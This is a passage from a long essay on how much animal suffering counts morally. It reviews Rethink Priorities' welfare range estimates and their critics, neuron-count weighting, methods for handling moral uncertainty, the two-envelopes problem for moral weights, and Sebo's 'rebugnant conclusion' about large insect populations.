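The animal's probability of sentience started from estimates three researchers made in 2019. The team adjusted it by comparing the animal's behaviour with what humans can do unconsciously, using a formula whose exponent Duffy calls somewhat arbitrary. For bees, this evidence raised the median only from 0.406 to 0.422, so the result still mostly reflects the researchers' initial judgement.

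### Reading the estimates

Fischer published the results in *Rethink Priorities’ Welfare Range Estimates* (2023). The last column in the table, from Duffy, helps to explain them.

| Species | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Median probability of sentience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 | 0.973 |
| Chicken | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 | 0.904 |
| Bee | 0 | 0.071 | 0.461 | 0.422 |
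| Salmon | 0 | 0.056 | 0.513 | 0.327 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 | 0.311 (borrowed from crabs) |
| Silkworm | 0 | 0.002 | 0.073 | 0.039 |

The intervals are extremely wide. By the project's own method, a shrimp's figure could be practically zero, but there is also a 5 percent chance that it is above 1.149, which is higher than a human's. Even these intervals understate the uncertainty, because they cover doubts about the traits and about which model is right, but not the possibility that the whole approach is mistaken.

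The low ends of the intervals come almost entirely from the neuron-count model. It has about 11 percent of the weight and gives much lower figures than the other models, so the bottom 5 percent of results all come from it. A pig has about 0.005 times as many neurons as a human, and the pig's 5th percentile is also 0.005. Without that model, the pig's interval would start at 0.199.

Many readers, and Fischer himself, find it implausible that bees rank above salmon, but he let the result stand because he saw no way to correct it that wasn't arbitrary. The last column suggests that bees rank higher because the team gave them a higher probability of sentience. Dividing each median by that probability gives about 0.17 for both animals, so by this method they would feel with almost the same intensity if they were sentient. The 2019 estimates didn't include salmon, so the team used the starting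 figures for crabs. If salmon had the chicken's probability of sentience instead, their median would be about 0.15, twice the bee's.

The medians are also the wrong figures for an expected value calculation, which requires the mean. In Duffy's simulations the mean for bees is 0.148, about double the median. For shrimp it is 0.19, more than six times the median, because a few models give very high values. Shrimp therefore rank above bees by the mean, although their median is less than half that of bees.

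Fischer trusts some broad comparisons more than the individual numbers. Assuming hedonism and sentience, he has a credence of 0.65 that the vertebrates in the study have welfare ranges within a factor of ten of a human's, and 0.6 that the invertebrates are within a factor of a hundred of those vertebrates. Together, these would put a sentient bee's welfare range at a thousandth of a human's or more, though a credence of 0.6 leaves a substantial chance that it is lower.

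### The revised figures

Fischer's *Weighing Animal Welfare* (2024) keeps the basic method but uses three models instead of nine. It gives 60 percent of the weight to a model based on counting traits, 30 percent to one based on the nervous system, and 10 percent to one on which all sentient animals have equal welfare ranges.

The figures for familiar farm animals changed little, falling from 0.515 to 0.44 for pigs and rising from 0.332 to 0.40 for chickens. The figures for smaller animals more than doubled, from 0.089 to 0.24 for carp, 0.031 to 0.08 for shrimp, and 0.013 to 0.073 for black soldier flies. Some of this reflects a switch from medians to means, though the book's means and medians are close.

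The equality model probably accounts for a large part of the estimates for small animals. At a weight of 10 percent, it guarantees every species an average welfare range of at least 0.1 if it is sentient, whatever the evidence about its traits. Multiplying that by Duffy's mean probability of 0.466 that bees are sentient gives a bee about 0.047 from this model alone. The 2023 estimates left the equality model out because critics could accuse it of biasing the results in favour of animals, and a chapter of the book rejects the philosopher Tatjana Višak's arguments for equal ranges. Ten percent may still be a fair allowance for the chance that this rejection is wrong, but the figure is the authors' judgement and does not come from evidence about flies or shrimp.

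In Rethink Priorities' announcement of the book, Fischer stands by the more modest conclusion that many farmed animals can probably feel pain nearly as intense as the worst human pain. Evidence about the animals' traits gives that claim some support for pigs and chickens, but much less for insects.

### Four choices that favoured animals

Laing runs a charity that helps people, and says this may bias him. In *Is RP’s Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?* (2024), he identified four choices that pushed the estimates up:

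- Most of the researchers were already sympathetic to animals, an effect that Laing did not try to quantify.
- They assumed hedonism, which he thinks raised the figures by a factor of 1.5 to 10.
- They gave little weight to neuron counts, for a factor of 1.5 to 5.
- They scored a trait such as anxiety-like behaviour the same in an animal as in a human, for a factor of 2 to 10.

Multiplying these together would make the figures between 5 and 500 times too high. The bee's median would fall to between 0.014 and 0.00014. Even the lower figure is about 140 times the one millionth used in the original calculation about insects.

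The choice of hedonism is the easiest to assess. On a rival view, objective list theory, things such as friendship and knowledge improve a life apart from the pleasure they bring, and humans have access to more of them. Rethink Priorities estimates that rejecting hedonism might cut the animal figures by only about two-thirds, because suffering matters a great deal on nearly every theory of welfare. That would leave the bee at about 0.024.

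Fischer replied that what matters is whether the choices were wrong, not whom they favoured. He added that some choices went against animals, since the team treated unknown traits as absent and gave animals no credit for abilities that humans lack, such as sensing magnetic fields. Laing doubts that these choices would change the results by more than a factor of two.

Fischer is right that a choice isn't mistaken just because it favours animals. But Laing's point about scoring hasn't been adequately answered. Giving a pig and a person the same score for anxiety-like behaviour assumes that the trait contributes equally to their welfare ranges, and the behavioural studies don't show that.

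### Discounting animals' pain by rank

Kagan's hierarchical view raises a different objection, that the same pain counts for less in a less sophisticated mind. Anyone who accepts this view would have to discount the project's figures further, even if the project had measured every feeling perfectly.

Rethink Priorities agrees that a discount would then be reasonable, but considers the hierarchical view very hard to defend. It is difficult to explain why sophistication should make the same pain matter more. Few people think that a brilliant person's toothache counts for more than anyone else's. Defenders can answer that the gap between a person and a bee is far greater than the gap between two people, and that a view on which enough bees outweigh a child must contain a mistake.

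The hierarchical view leaves the size of the discount open. A factor of 100 would reduce the bee's median to 0.0007. If the bee's figure applied to all insects, the discount would have to be a factor of about ninety million to bring it below one in a billion, the level at which humanity comes out ahead. A hierarchical view could include a discount that steep, but its defenders would need a reason for choosing that number other than wanting to avoid the conclusion.

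### Counting neurons

Before the project, some people weighted animals by their number of neurons. Fischer compares this with economists' use of income as an imperfect but available measure of human welfare. Neuron counts are fairly objective, and Laing adds that they match intelligence and common intuitions reasonably well.

Adam Shriver argues in a report for Rethink Priorities that the number of neurons an animal has is a poor guide to how much its experience counts. How much information a brain can process also depends on how fast its neurons fire, how densely they are packed and how they connect. Large bodies need many neurons just for movement and sensation, and those neurons may have nothing to do with how much an animal can suffer.

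How much an animal's experience counts depends heavily on how steeply welfare rises with the number of neurons. In *Total number of neurons and welfare of animal populations*, Vasco Grilo estimates an animal's welfare range by dividing its number of neurons by a human's and raising the result to a power. An exponent of 1 makes the welfare range proportional to the number of neurons, and an exponent of 0.5 makes it proportional to the square root. He finds that an exponent of 0.188 fits the estimates in Fischer's book well, and in a separate comment he treats values from 0 to 2 as reasonable.

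A honeybee has roughly a million neurons and a human about 86 billion, a ratio of 0.000012. (Duffy's table gives bees 0.0000013, which looks like a slip, since it would leave them with fewer neurons than Grilo gives ants.) Grilo's formula then gives these figures for a bee:

| Exponent | Bee's welfare range relative to a human's |
|---|---|
| 0.188 (fits the 2024 book) | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.0034 |
| 1 | 0.000012 |
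| 2 | 0.00000000014 |

Proportional weighting reduces the bee's figure about six thousandfold from the published median, but it doesn't put humanity as a whole ahead of insects. By Grilo's count, the ants in the world's soil have 18 times as many neurons as all humans together. Only the exponent of 2 puts the bee's figure below one in a billion. To get the traditional ranking from neuron counts, one has to believe that doubling a brain's neurons much more than doubles what it can feel.

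Giving neuron counts some credence lowers the bee's estimate much less than adopting them outright. Adding the neuron model at one-ninth weight lowered the bee's mean from 0.165 to 0.148, a fall of about a ninth. Because the model's value for bees is close to zero, it reduces the average roughly in proportion to its weight. Even at a weight of one half, the mean would be about 0.08. Fischer used the same reasoning against Laing, noting that a 20 percent credence that animals have no welfare range at all would not come close to cutting the estimates tenfold.

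The arithmetic is correct, but averaging makes sense only if the weights on the models are informative. Someone replying to Laing's essay imagined asking seven-year-olds how gravity weakens with distance. If 60 percent chose the correct exponent of −2, 20 percent chose −20 and 20 percent chose −200, the average would be −45.2, which is absurd. The answers would show only that the children don't know the exponent. The weights on the welfare models may be almost as uninformative. If so, the mean for bees mainly reflects which models the team thought to include.

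### A toy model and the burden of proof

In *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, James Brobin (2026) concentrates on the trait-counting model, which has the most weight in the book. A shrimp and a bonobo might both get credit for being social, although a bonobo's social life is probably far more complex. If the model used 5,000 narrowly defined traits instead of 48, the gap between cognitively sophisticated animals and others would probably widen. It's also unclear whether some traits belong on the list. Anxiety might intensify an animal's worst experience, or it might displace other bad feelings without making that experience any worse.

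Brobin's most damaging point is that traits might multiply each other's effects, whereas counting them assumes that each adds a fixed amount to an animal's welfare range. An animal with 24 of the 48 traits would have half a human's range under simple addition, an eighth if the totals were cubed, and about one seventeen-millionth if each trait doubled the range. Brobin doesn't propose a figure for bees, but if the bee's 0.17 before the discount for sentience were a simple share of traits, cubing would reduce its final figure to about 0.002, and doubling the range with each trait would reduce it much further.

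Fischer replied that he agreed with all these limitations. He called the models "toy models; no one should trust them on their own", and said he had never taken the precise numbers very seriously. He thought some corrections would raise the estimates and others would lower them. For example, better research on neglected species might reveal more traits in fish and flies, while scoring traits by degree would probably widen the gap with humans.

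Fischer defends the project by placing the burden of proof on anyone who claims that species differ greatly, since he sees no strong reason to expect large differences if only the intensity of feeling matters. This default helps explain why the figures are so high. A sceptic could just as reasonably start by assuming that a brain with a million neurons feels much less than one with 86 billion, and ask for evidence that it doesn't. We can't tell from the available studies which starting point is better. Fischer recommends low confidence in his estimates, but also in the alternatives.

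### Whether feelings can be compared across species

All of these corrections assume a common scale for humans and animals, which Birch rejects. Much of animal welfare science avoids the problem by ranking conditions without saying how far apart they are. Fischer noted in 2025 that a ranking is often enough in practice. A farmer can monitor moderate welfare problems and act on severe ones without knowing how many times worse the severe ones are.

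The hen calculation needs more than a ranking, because calling a hen's range a tenth of a human's requires a ratio scale, with a true zero and equal units, that covers both species. Heather Browning argues in *The measurability of subjective animal welfare* (2022) that there is sufficient reason to believe subjective welfare has the structure such a scale requires, but it could have that structure and still not be measurable in practice. Welfare Footprint, which estimates how much time animals spend in pain, defines intensity mostly by how far the pain disrupts the animal. A pain that stops a bee from doing anything else and one that does the same to a person would both count as extreme, though they may not be equally intense.

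Experiences may differ in size as well as intensity. Laing quotes Phil Trammell's suggestion that a human and a fly could feel things equally intensely and still differ in welfare for this reason. A person in pain might have more experience that is painful than a fly does, much as a wide field of view contains more than a narrow one. The project's trait counts weren't designed to detect such a difference.

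Comparisons between people face a milder version of the same problem. Nobody has felt someone else's toothache, yet doctors compare patients' pain using behaviour, bodily changes and what patients say. People also have very similar brains, which gives some reason to think that similar signs mean similar feelings, though that reason is weaker for a pig and much weaker for a bee.

If there is no answer to how a bee's experience compares with a person's, the bee's figure is undefined rather than low, and the multiplication in the argument about insects cannot be done. The same doubt undermines a common reply to that argument, that a bee's pain is obviously too faint to matter beside a person's, because the reply also compares experiences across species.

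## Weighing moral theories that disagree about animals

Even if we knew exactly what a chicken feels, Singer and Kant would still disagree about whether people owe the chicken anything. A person who finds both partly convincing still has to decide what to eat. Philosophers have proposed several ways to make such decisions, and some deny that moral doubts should affect them at all.

### Expected choiceworthiness

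MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, recommend handling doubts about morality in the same way as doubts about the facts. An option's choiceworthiness, according to a theory, is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, including reasons of self-interest. If the theories share a common scale, a person can multiply each theory's figure by their credence in that theory and add up the results:

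EC(*A*) = *C*(*T*₁) × *CW*₁(*A*) + *C*(*T*₂) × *CW*₂(*A*) + …

Here EC(*A*) is the expected choiceworthiness of act *A*, *C*(*T*₁) is the person's credence in the first theory, and *CW*₁(*A*) is the choiceworthiness of *A* according to that theory. The person should choose the act with the highest expected choiceworthiness.

In one of the book's examples, Harry is choosing between chicken and a vegetarian meal. The chicken would give him pleasure worth 100 units. The vegetarian meal would give him pleasure worth 10 and harm no animal. On a view the book calls Ordinary Morality, an animal's welfare counts one ten-thousandth as much as a human's, and the harm to the chicken counts as 1 unit. On the view that all animals are equal, the same harm counts as 10,000.

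| | Ordinary Morality | All animals are equal | Expected choiceworthiness with a credence of 0.1 in equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 100 − 1 = 99 | 100 − 10,000 = −9,900 | 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × (−9,900) = −900.9 |
| Vegetarian | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Even though Harry is 90 percent confident in Ordinary Morality, he should eat the vegetables. The two meals are equally good choices when his credence in equality is about 0.9 percent, so he should choose the chicken only if he is more than 99 percent sure of Ordinary Morality.

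This rule can favour an act that is wrong on every theory the person takes seriously. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a woman, Anne, and a chimpanzee, Charlotte. The whole vial would give Anne 50 units of welfare or Charlotte 100, and half a vial would give either of them 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's. Giving the whole vial to either patient has an expected value of 50, while splitting it has an expected value of 73.5. Susan knows that splitting it is slightly wrong, because the first view favours giving it all to Anne and the second favours giving it all to Charlotte, but either of those choices has an even chance of being terribly wrong.

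It can make sense to assign probabilities to moral claims even if any moral truths that exist could not have been otherwise, because the same is true in mathematics. The thousandth digit of π could not have been different, yet someone who hasn't worked it out could sensibly pay up to ten cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is a 7. The book also describes a woman who is unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about which experiences make something a person, and it would be strange if she had to find out before deciding whether to eat one.

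The same method can estimate the value of moral inquiry. Suppose a foundation can spend $10 million either on preventing malaria, which would add 100,000 healthy years to human lives, or on campaigns that would keep 380 million hens out of cages. Its leader is 99 percent sure that keeping a hen out of a cage has no value, and thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. The campaigns then have an expected value of 38,000 human years, so she should fund malaria prevention. But if the less likely view is right, the campaigns would do 3.7 million years' more good than malaria prevention. A 1 percent chance of discovering this is worth 37,000 years, or $3.7 million at the malaria program's cost of $100 per year, yet philanthropists almost never spend money on such questions.

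### Following one theory or dividing power among several

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman argue that people should instead act on the theory they find most credible, turning to the next one only if the first permits every option. This doesn't require a common scale, which they doubt exists, and it prevents an improbable theory from determining the choice just because its stakes are enormous. But it also allows Harry to eat chicken if he finds Ordinary Morality even slightly more credible, however grave the wrong might be. Susan may give the whole vial to either patient but may not split it.

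MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think the deeper problem is how to count theories. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.4 in Kant's view of animals and 0.6 in unitarianism. If they then divide unitarianism into two slightly different versions and give each a credence of 0.3, Kant's view becomes their favourite theory, even though their credence in it is still 0.4.

Gustafsson and Torpman reply that two versions are the same theory if the person is certain she will never face a choice on which they differ. That standard is so strict that a person's favourite theory may have very little of her credence. Someone might have a credence of 0.02 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in each of 98 theories that give extra weight to the worse off, each in a slightly different way. She would then have to follow utilitarianism even when all 98 theories condemned the act. Choosing the act that is most likely to be permissible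 avoids the problem of how to count theories, but it still ignores how serious a mistake would be.

Another approach is to imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. Brian Tomasik favours this in *Two Envelopes Problem for Brain Size and Moral Uncertainty*, published on his website Reducing Suffering. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt have studied a version that uses bargaining theory from economics.

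If delegates for animal equality held a tenth of the seats in Harry's parliament, they could not ban chicken outright, but they might persuade the majority to give up the cruellest farm products by conceding something the majority cared about more. The simplest deal over a charitable budget would be to split it in proportion to seats. Someone with a credence of 0.1 that insects matter would then give them about a tenth of the budget, whereas multiplying that credence by the stakes might lead to giving them all of it.

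The parliament therefore leads to much less extreme conclusions, but partly by ignoring how many animals are affected. Under the simple deal, insects would get the same tenth whether there were a million of them or 10¹⁹. A more elaborate bargain could take numbers into account, but its terms would depend on what happens if the delegates fail to agree, and someone has to stipulate that.

### The argument from moral risk

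Some philosophers think people can decide whether to eat meat without such exact credences. A driver who speeds round a blind corner gets to work slightly earlier but may badly injure someone, so she should slow down even if the road is probably clear. By the same reasoning, someone who doubts that animals matter should still avoid meat, because eating it may be gravely wrong and abstaining is surely permitted.

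In *Don't Know, Don't Kill*, Guerrero (2007) defends the principle that, roughly, people should not kill something if doing so may well be wrong and they have an alternative that is definitely permissible. Guerrero uses this principle to argue against killing and eating certain animals.

In *Abortion and Moral Risk* (2011), Moller gives the example of Frank, the dean of a medical school, who must choose between two research plans. All ten members of his ethics committee consider plan B permissible, but four consider plan A a moral catastrophe. Frank chooses plan A because it involves slightly less paperwork. This seems clearly wrong, even though most of the committee had no objection to plan A. Moller draws the moderate conclusion that moral risk is one reason among others and can be outweighed.

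He also found that audiences reacted differently to the argument depending on whether his main example was vegetarianism or abortion, and were noticeably hostile to the abortion version. He allows that the two cases may differ. Still, anyone who finds the argument convincing only when it concerns meat should ask whether they are judging the reasoning or its conclusion.

### Whether moral doubts should count at all

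Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, argues that taking moral risks is not wrong in itself. He compares two women. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and reaches for an unmarked bottle that almost certainly contains syrup but might contain arsenic. Martha has studied the arguments about meat and concluded, correctly in the example, that eating steak is permissible, though she isn't certain. Carla must not use the bottle, but Weatherson thinks Martha may order the steak.

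Weatherson thinks the cases differ because Carla might poison people who she knows matter, while Martha already knows what happened to the cow and is unsure only about its moral significance. If Martha ordered tofu to be safe, she would be doing it to avoid wrongdoing, whatever that turns out to be, and not for the cow, because she doesn't think its interests outweigh her dinner. Following the philosopher Michael Smith, Weatherson calls this kind of motive a fetish. A good person jumps into a river because a child is drowning, without also needing to think that rescue is morally right.

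He treats Frank's case the same way. If the four dissenters know something about plan A's effects that Frank doesn't, Frank should listen to them, but only because he is running an ordinary factual risk. If they know the same facts but accept a different moral theory, Frank doesn't need to change his plans.

Weatherson also thinks the simplest principle behind the argument from moral risk is incoherent. The principle is that it is wrong to do anything that might be wrong when a safe option is available. Someone who knew this was true and was 90 percent sure that eating meat was permissible could work out that eating it was definitely wrong for her. She would then have to give up her 90 percent confidence, yet it seems reasonable to be 90 percent sure about a hard question.

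Harman (2015) argues in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty* that if what people ought to do depends on their moral credences, then people who are certain of a terrible view ought to act on it, and we can't blame them when they do. She gives the example of Max, who kills innocent people for his Mafia family because he sincerely believes that loyalty requires it, and she thinks he is plainly to blame.

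Another of her characters, Bob, has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught her twin brother. After listening to some conservative speeches, he has a credence of 0.1 that teaching a woman to drive is a grave moral wrong. If the wrong would be grave enough, he should break his promise according to expected choiceworthiness. Harman says that he should teach her, and that she could rightly resent him if he refused. On Harman's view, people's factual doubts affect what they should do, but their moral doubts usually don't. The chef with a hundred crabs should therefore consider the chance that crabs feel pain and disregard his doubts about whether their pain matters.

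MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply to the charge of fetishism that a decent person cares both about animals' suffering and about whether she is doing wrong. It would be a defect to care only about the second, but also never to consider it. They also distinguish two senses of "ought". Susan ought not to split the drug in one sense, because both her theories favour something else, but in another sense she obviously ought to, and she can accept this without changing her credence in either theory. Similarly, a risky meal can be unreasonable without being certainly wrong, so the 90 percent credence need not change. Weatherson anticipates this kind of reply, but finds it odd to call Martha irrational while denying that she has done anything immoral.

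Sepielli (2017) replies to Harman that the probabilities that matter are the ones people's evidence supports, which may differ from the credences they actually have. Max's certainty would then excuse him only if he had good grounds for it, and a few speeches would hardly justify Bob's 10 percent credence.

Harman's examples are persuasive largely because the reader already knows that Max is wrong, and so is Bob's conservative speaker. Few people can claim to know how much a bee's pain matters, and telling the rest to act on whichever theory is true doesn't help them. But Harman shows that a moral credence shouldn't affect a decision merely because somebody holds it. Some versions of the argument about insects assign a credence of 0.1 to their ethical premise. That figure needs a defence, just as the probability of sentience does.

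### Risks on both sides

MacAskill (2019), in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, accepts that moral uncertainty should affect decisions but thinks philosophers have applied it too simply. Abstaining from meat is not the better choice on every moral view. If animals don't matter, someone who skips the chicken gives up a pleasure for nothing and has more reason to eat it. Anyone arguing for abstaining must therefore address how likely it is that eating the chicken is wrong and how bad that wrong would be.

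Some of the reasons for buying meat are moral. Buying beef or lamb leads farmers to breed more cattle and sheep, and some of these animals seem to have moderately happy lives. If it is good to create happy lives, which is disputed in population ethics, then refusing to buy the meat may be the wrong choice. This argument does not support eating factory-farmed chickens if their lives contain more misery than happiness. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think the case against eating them is basically right, but point out that it relies on a judgement about which lives are worth living.

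A restricted diet may also come at the expense of other people. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2016 that donating about $3,200 could do as much good as saving a life in a poor country. A diet that cost an extra $1.53 a week would add up to about that much over forty years. If the affluent have strong duties to the poor, they might do better to eat whatever is cheapest and donate the savings.

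The law has no safe option either. As Weatherson notes, crediting Moller, a legislator who bans meat risks restricting people's freedom without sufficient reason.

Someone who thinks insects may matter morally can't avoid the risk of harming them by eating tofu, because farmers kill insects to grow soybeans. They have to compare one harm with another, which requires numerical estimates. The argument from moral risk is therefore fairly strong against factory-farmed chicken but gives little guidance about insects.

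MacAskill raises a further difficulty with the numbers. Harry's table assumed that human welfare has the same value on both theories, so making animals equal meant raising the value of the chicken. Someone could instead make them equal by lowering the value of humans. The harm to the chicken would then stay at 1 unit, while Harry's pleasure in eating it would shrink from 100 units to 0.01.

| | Ordinary Morality | Equality by raising animals | Equality by lowering humans |
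|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 99 | −9,900 | −0.99 |
| Vegetarian | 10 | 10 | 0.001 |
| Credence in equality needed before Harry should abstain | – | 0.009 | 0.989 |

Both versions of equality rank the two meals in the same order, but on one Harry should abstain if he has even slight credence in equality, and on the other only if he is nearly certain of it. MacAskill thinks a person can reasonably have some credence in each version. The version with higher stakes will then tend to determine what Harry should do, although following it starts to look like fanaticism when his credence in it is very small.

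### The two-envelopes problem

Harry's difficulty resembles an old puzzle. One envelope contains twice as much money as another, and someone picks one at random. The other envelope contains either twice as much as theirs or half as much, so it seems to be worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 times as much, and they should swap. But by the same reasoning, they should then swap back.

Ackermans (2025) traces different versions of the puzzle to different mistakes, one of which is overlooking that the unit of measurement varies. Suppose the envelopes contain $10 and $20. Someone holding the $10 would gain $10 by swapping, and someone holding the $20 would lose $10, so on average swapping gains nothing. The 1.25 comes from measuring in units of "what I have now", which is $10 in one case and $20 in the other.

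Tomasik describes a similar problem for moral weights. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 that a bee's pain counts a thousandth as much as a human's, and 0.5 that it counts the same. In human units, the bee's expected weight is

0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5005

or about half a human. But the person could just as well start with the bee and ask how much a human is worth:

0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 1 = 500.5 bees

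On this calculation a bee is worth 1/500.5 of a human, or about 0.002, which is some 250 times less than before.

| Held constant | If the bee counts a thousandth: human, bee | If they count equally: human, bee | Average: human, bee | Bee relative to human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human = 1 | 1, 0.001 | 1, 1 | 1, 0.5005 | 0.5005 |
| Bee = 1 | 1,000, 1 | 1, 1 | 500.5, 1 | 0.002 |

Switching from human units to bee units multiplies both figures in the unequal theory by 1,000 and leaves the equal theory unchanged. The ratio between a human and a bee stays the same within each theory, but the unequal theory now has a thousand times more influence on the average. In human units, almost all of the bee's expected weight comes from the equal theory, whereas in bee units, almost all of the human's expected weight comes from the unequal theory.

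With these figures, insects outweigh humanity whichever unit is used. Even if every insect had a weight of only 0.002, together they would outweigh humanity more than two million times over. But the choice of unit would determine whether insects outweigh humanity if the unequal theory put a bee at a trillionth of a human instead of a thousandth. The bee's weight would still be about 0.5 in human units, but in bee units it would fall to about two trillionths, and all 10¹⁹ insects together would count for only 20 million people.

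The calculation in bee units fails if one of the theories gives bees no weight, as Kant's does, because a human is then worth infinitely many bees on that theory, and therefore on average too. Using human units avoids this problem but requires assuming that a healthy human year has the same value on each theory. The foundation's leader had to assume this about her two views to compare hens with malaria prevention.

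### Choosing a unit or refusing a single figure

In *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, Michael St. Jules defends measuring moral weight in human units. He argues that people know pain and pleasure from their own lives and judge the value of other animals' experiences by comparison, so it makes sense to hold the value of human experience constant and let the value of other animals' experience, such as a bee's, vary. Until about December 2023, St. Jules was very sceptical of such comparisons because they seemed arbitrary. He grants that modesty about morality might favour also using animals' own units, or making no comparison at all, but he doubts that either would particularly support putting humans first.

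*The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights Project* (Shiller 2024) considers whether the problem affects Rethink Priorities' figures, which are all relative to a human. In a comment on the essay, a reader asked what would happen if the other party were a sentient alien instead of an elephant. The alien might well question the use of human units.

When the disagreement is moral, knowing what a burn feels like gives people a familiar starting point, but it doesn't tell them whether treating bees as equals should mean giving the bee more value or the human less. Measuring value in human units is a reasonable convention, but it goes too far to say that the theories require it.

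One can also put each theory on its own scale. The zero-one rule sets the worst possible outcome at 0 and the best at 1 on every theory, so that no theory has more influence just because its numbers are bigger. Suppose one human and one bee are in danger. Saving the human achieves 1,000/1,001 of the possible improvement on the unequal theory and half of it on the equal theory. Averaging the two figures for the human, and the corresponding two for the bee, makes the bee worth about a third as much as the human. But if a thousand bees are in danger alongside the human, the rule makes each bee worth only about 0.003 as much as the human, and a bee's pain should not matter a hundred times less because other bees are also in danger.

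Tomasik rejects the zero-one rule for another reason. If someone is unsure whether only their own welfare matters or the welfare of all animals does, the rule would probably recommend selfishness, because it is far easier to bring one person close to the best possible life than to do the same for every animal on Earth. The rule also can't be applied to theories on which outcomes could always be better or worse, because they have no best outcome to set at 1.

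Tomasik advises against using a single figure. If one moral view gives a chicken two-thirds of a human's weight and another gives it a tenth, he thinks the two sides should bargain over how to spend the money rather than average the weights to 0.38. Holden Karnofsky argued similarly when he ran the foundation Open Philanthropy, and favoured dividing its money among several "worldviews" over ranking every grant on one scale.

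*Multiplier Arguments are often flawed* gives the example of someone who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that hedonism is true. If it is true, helping animals does 500 times as much good as helping people. If it is false, helping people is worth 1,000 units and helping animals is worth 1. With the units chosen in the example, helping people has the higher expected value. The essay adds that this is not a decisive objection to helping animals. It does mean that donors can't settle the matter by multiplying a large ratio by their credence in the theory behind it.

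When the scale is arbitrary, the most honest response is to refuse to give a single figure. This works well for budgets, which are easy to divide, but less well when a runaway trolley will hit either a neighbour or a colony of ants, because that choice can't be divided. Delegates representing the theories could trade votes on this decision for votes on later ones, or draw lots, but a person who wants to know which track is worse would still have no answer.

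### When the uncertainty is only about facts

The problem disappears if the person accepts a single moral theory and is unsure only about the facts. Suppose someone is certain that equally intense pains count equally, and knows how intense a particular human pain is. They have a credence of 0.5 that a bee's pain is a thousandth as intense, and 0.5 that it is equally intense. The bee's pain then has an expected weight of 0.5005 times that of the human pain. The calculation in bee units is a mistake, like the one with the envelopes, because "one bee's pain" is a thousand times more intense in one case than in the other and so can't serve as a unit.

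Tomasik gives a similar example in which pleasure depends entirely on how fast certain neurons fire. Scientists have measured the firing rate in humans but not in elephants. If a human's pleasure is 1, and two elephants' combined pleasure is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2, the elephants' expected pleasure is 1.25 and there is no paradox.

The result depends on treating the human's experience as the known quantity. If scientists had measured the bee's pain and were unsure whether the human's was equally intense or a thousand times as intense, the right figure would be 0.002. People know their own pain much better than a bee's, which is a good reason to use human units for questions of fact.

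Whether insects are sentient is a question of fact, so multiplying their number by the probability that they are sentient doesn't create a two-envelopes problem. Averaging Rethink Priorities' models doesn't create one either, if the models are competing estimates of how much an animal feels compared with a known human benchmark. But the choice between unitarianism and Kagan's hierarchical view is a moral one, so averaging their weights for a bee requires a common scale, and the facts about bees don't determine that scale.

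Someone unsure about using neuron counts to compare animals may have a factual doubt, about whether a larger brain feels more, or a moral one, about whether the same feeling counts for more in a larger brain. They need to decide which question they are unsure about before averaging an estimate based on neuron counts with other estimates.

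## Adding up very many small lives

Suppose scientists established that ants are sentient, and everyone agreed on how much an ant can feel. Multiplying that figure by the number of ants would give a total, but people could still dispute how much the total matters. Perhaps no number of faint pleasures amounts to one great one, or perhaps how well lives go on average matters rather than the total amount of happiness. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, mostly with humans in mind.

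### From people to ants

On the total view, one population is better than another if it contains more total welfare. *The Rebugnant Conclusion* (Sebo, 2023) gives a numerical example of where this leads. Two million people with 999,999 units of pleasure each seem better than one million people with a million units each, since there are twice as many of them and they are almost as happy. Four million people with 999,998 units each seem better still. If we keep doubling the population and taking away a unit, we end up with an immense number of people with one unit each, whose lives are barely worth living. On the total view, this population is better than all the earlier ones. Derek Parfit, whose book *Reasons and Persons* (1984) started the modern debate, called this the repugnant conclusion.

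The beings with barely good lives don't have to be human. Suppose a good human life contains 100 units of welfare and a pleasant ant life contains a millionth of that, or 0.0001 units:

8 billion people × 100 = 800 billion units

10 quadrillion ants × 0.0001 = 1 trillion units

If we had to choose which of these populations should exist, and nothing else were at stake, the total view would favour the ants. Sebo calls this the "rebugnant conclusion". Ten quadrillion is only a thousandth of the number of insects alive today.

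### Which ways out Sebo accepts

A utilitarian can resist the conclusion in theory by giving up part of utilitarianism. Someone who rejects hedonism might deny that a person's well-being and an ant's can be compared. Someone who rejects the total view can deny that the population with the most pleasure is best. One can also grant that the ants' world is better but deny that anyone has a duty to bring about the best world. Sebo thinks it is better to accept the conclusion than to make any of these changes, though he allows that others may disagree. He argues that every moral theory has some implications that seem implausible.

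In practice, he expects utilitarians to avoid the conclusion for now. It is easy to produce more insects but hard to give them good lives, because many small animals have huge numbers of young, most of which soon die. Utilitarians also have reason to put humanity first, since humans must survive to fill the distant future with happy beings. Finally, real policies lead to mixed populations, so nobody has to choose between a world of people and a world of ants, and the small animals in a mixed population may have more pain than pleasure.

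Sebo finds this last point plausible but doesn't think the other two are decisive. He thinks people may learn how to improve insects' lives, and that the appeal to the distant future replaces one surprising conclusion with another, because the beings who should fill that future may also be non-human, perhaps artificial minds.

Even now, he thinks, we should take account of the insects that farming, deforestation and development create or destroy. Doing so could greatly change how we judge climate change. A warmer world may have more small animals relative to large ones. If those animals have lives worth living, a utilitarian might have to count warming as an improvement in the short term, and object to it mainly because it endangers humanity's survival.

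### Mice and engineered gnats

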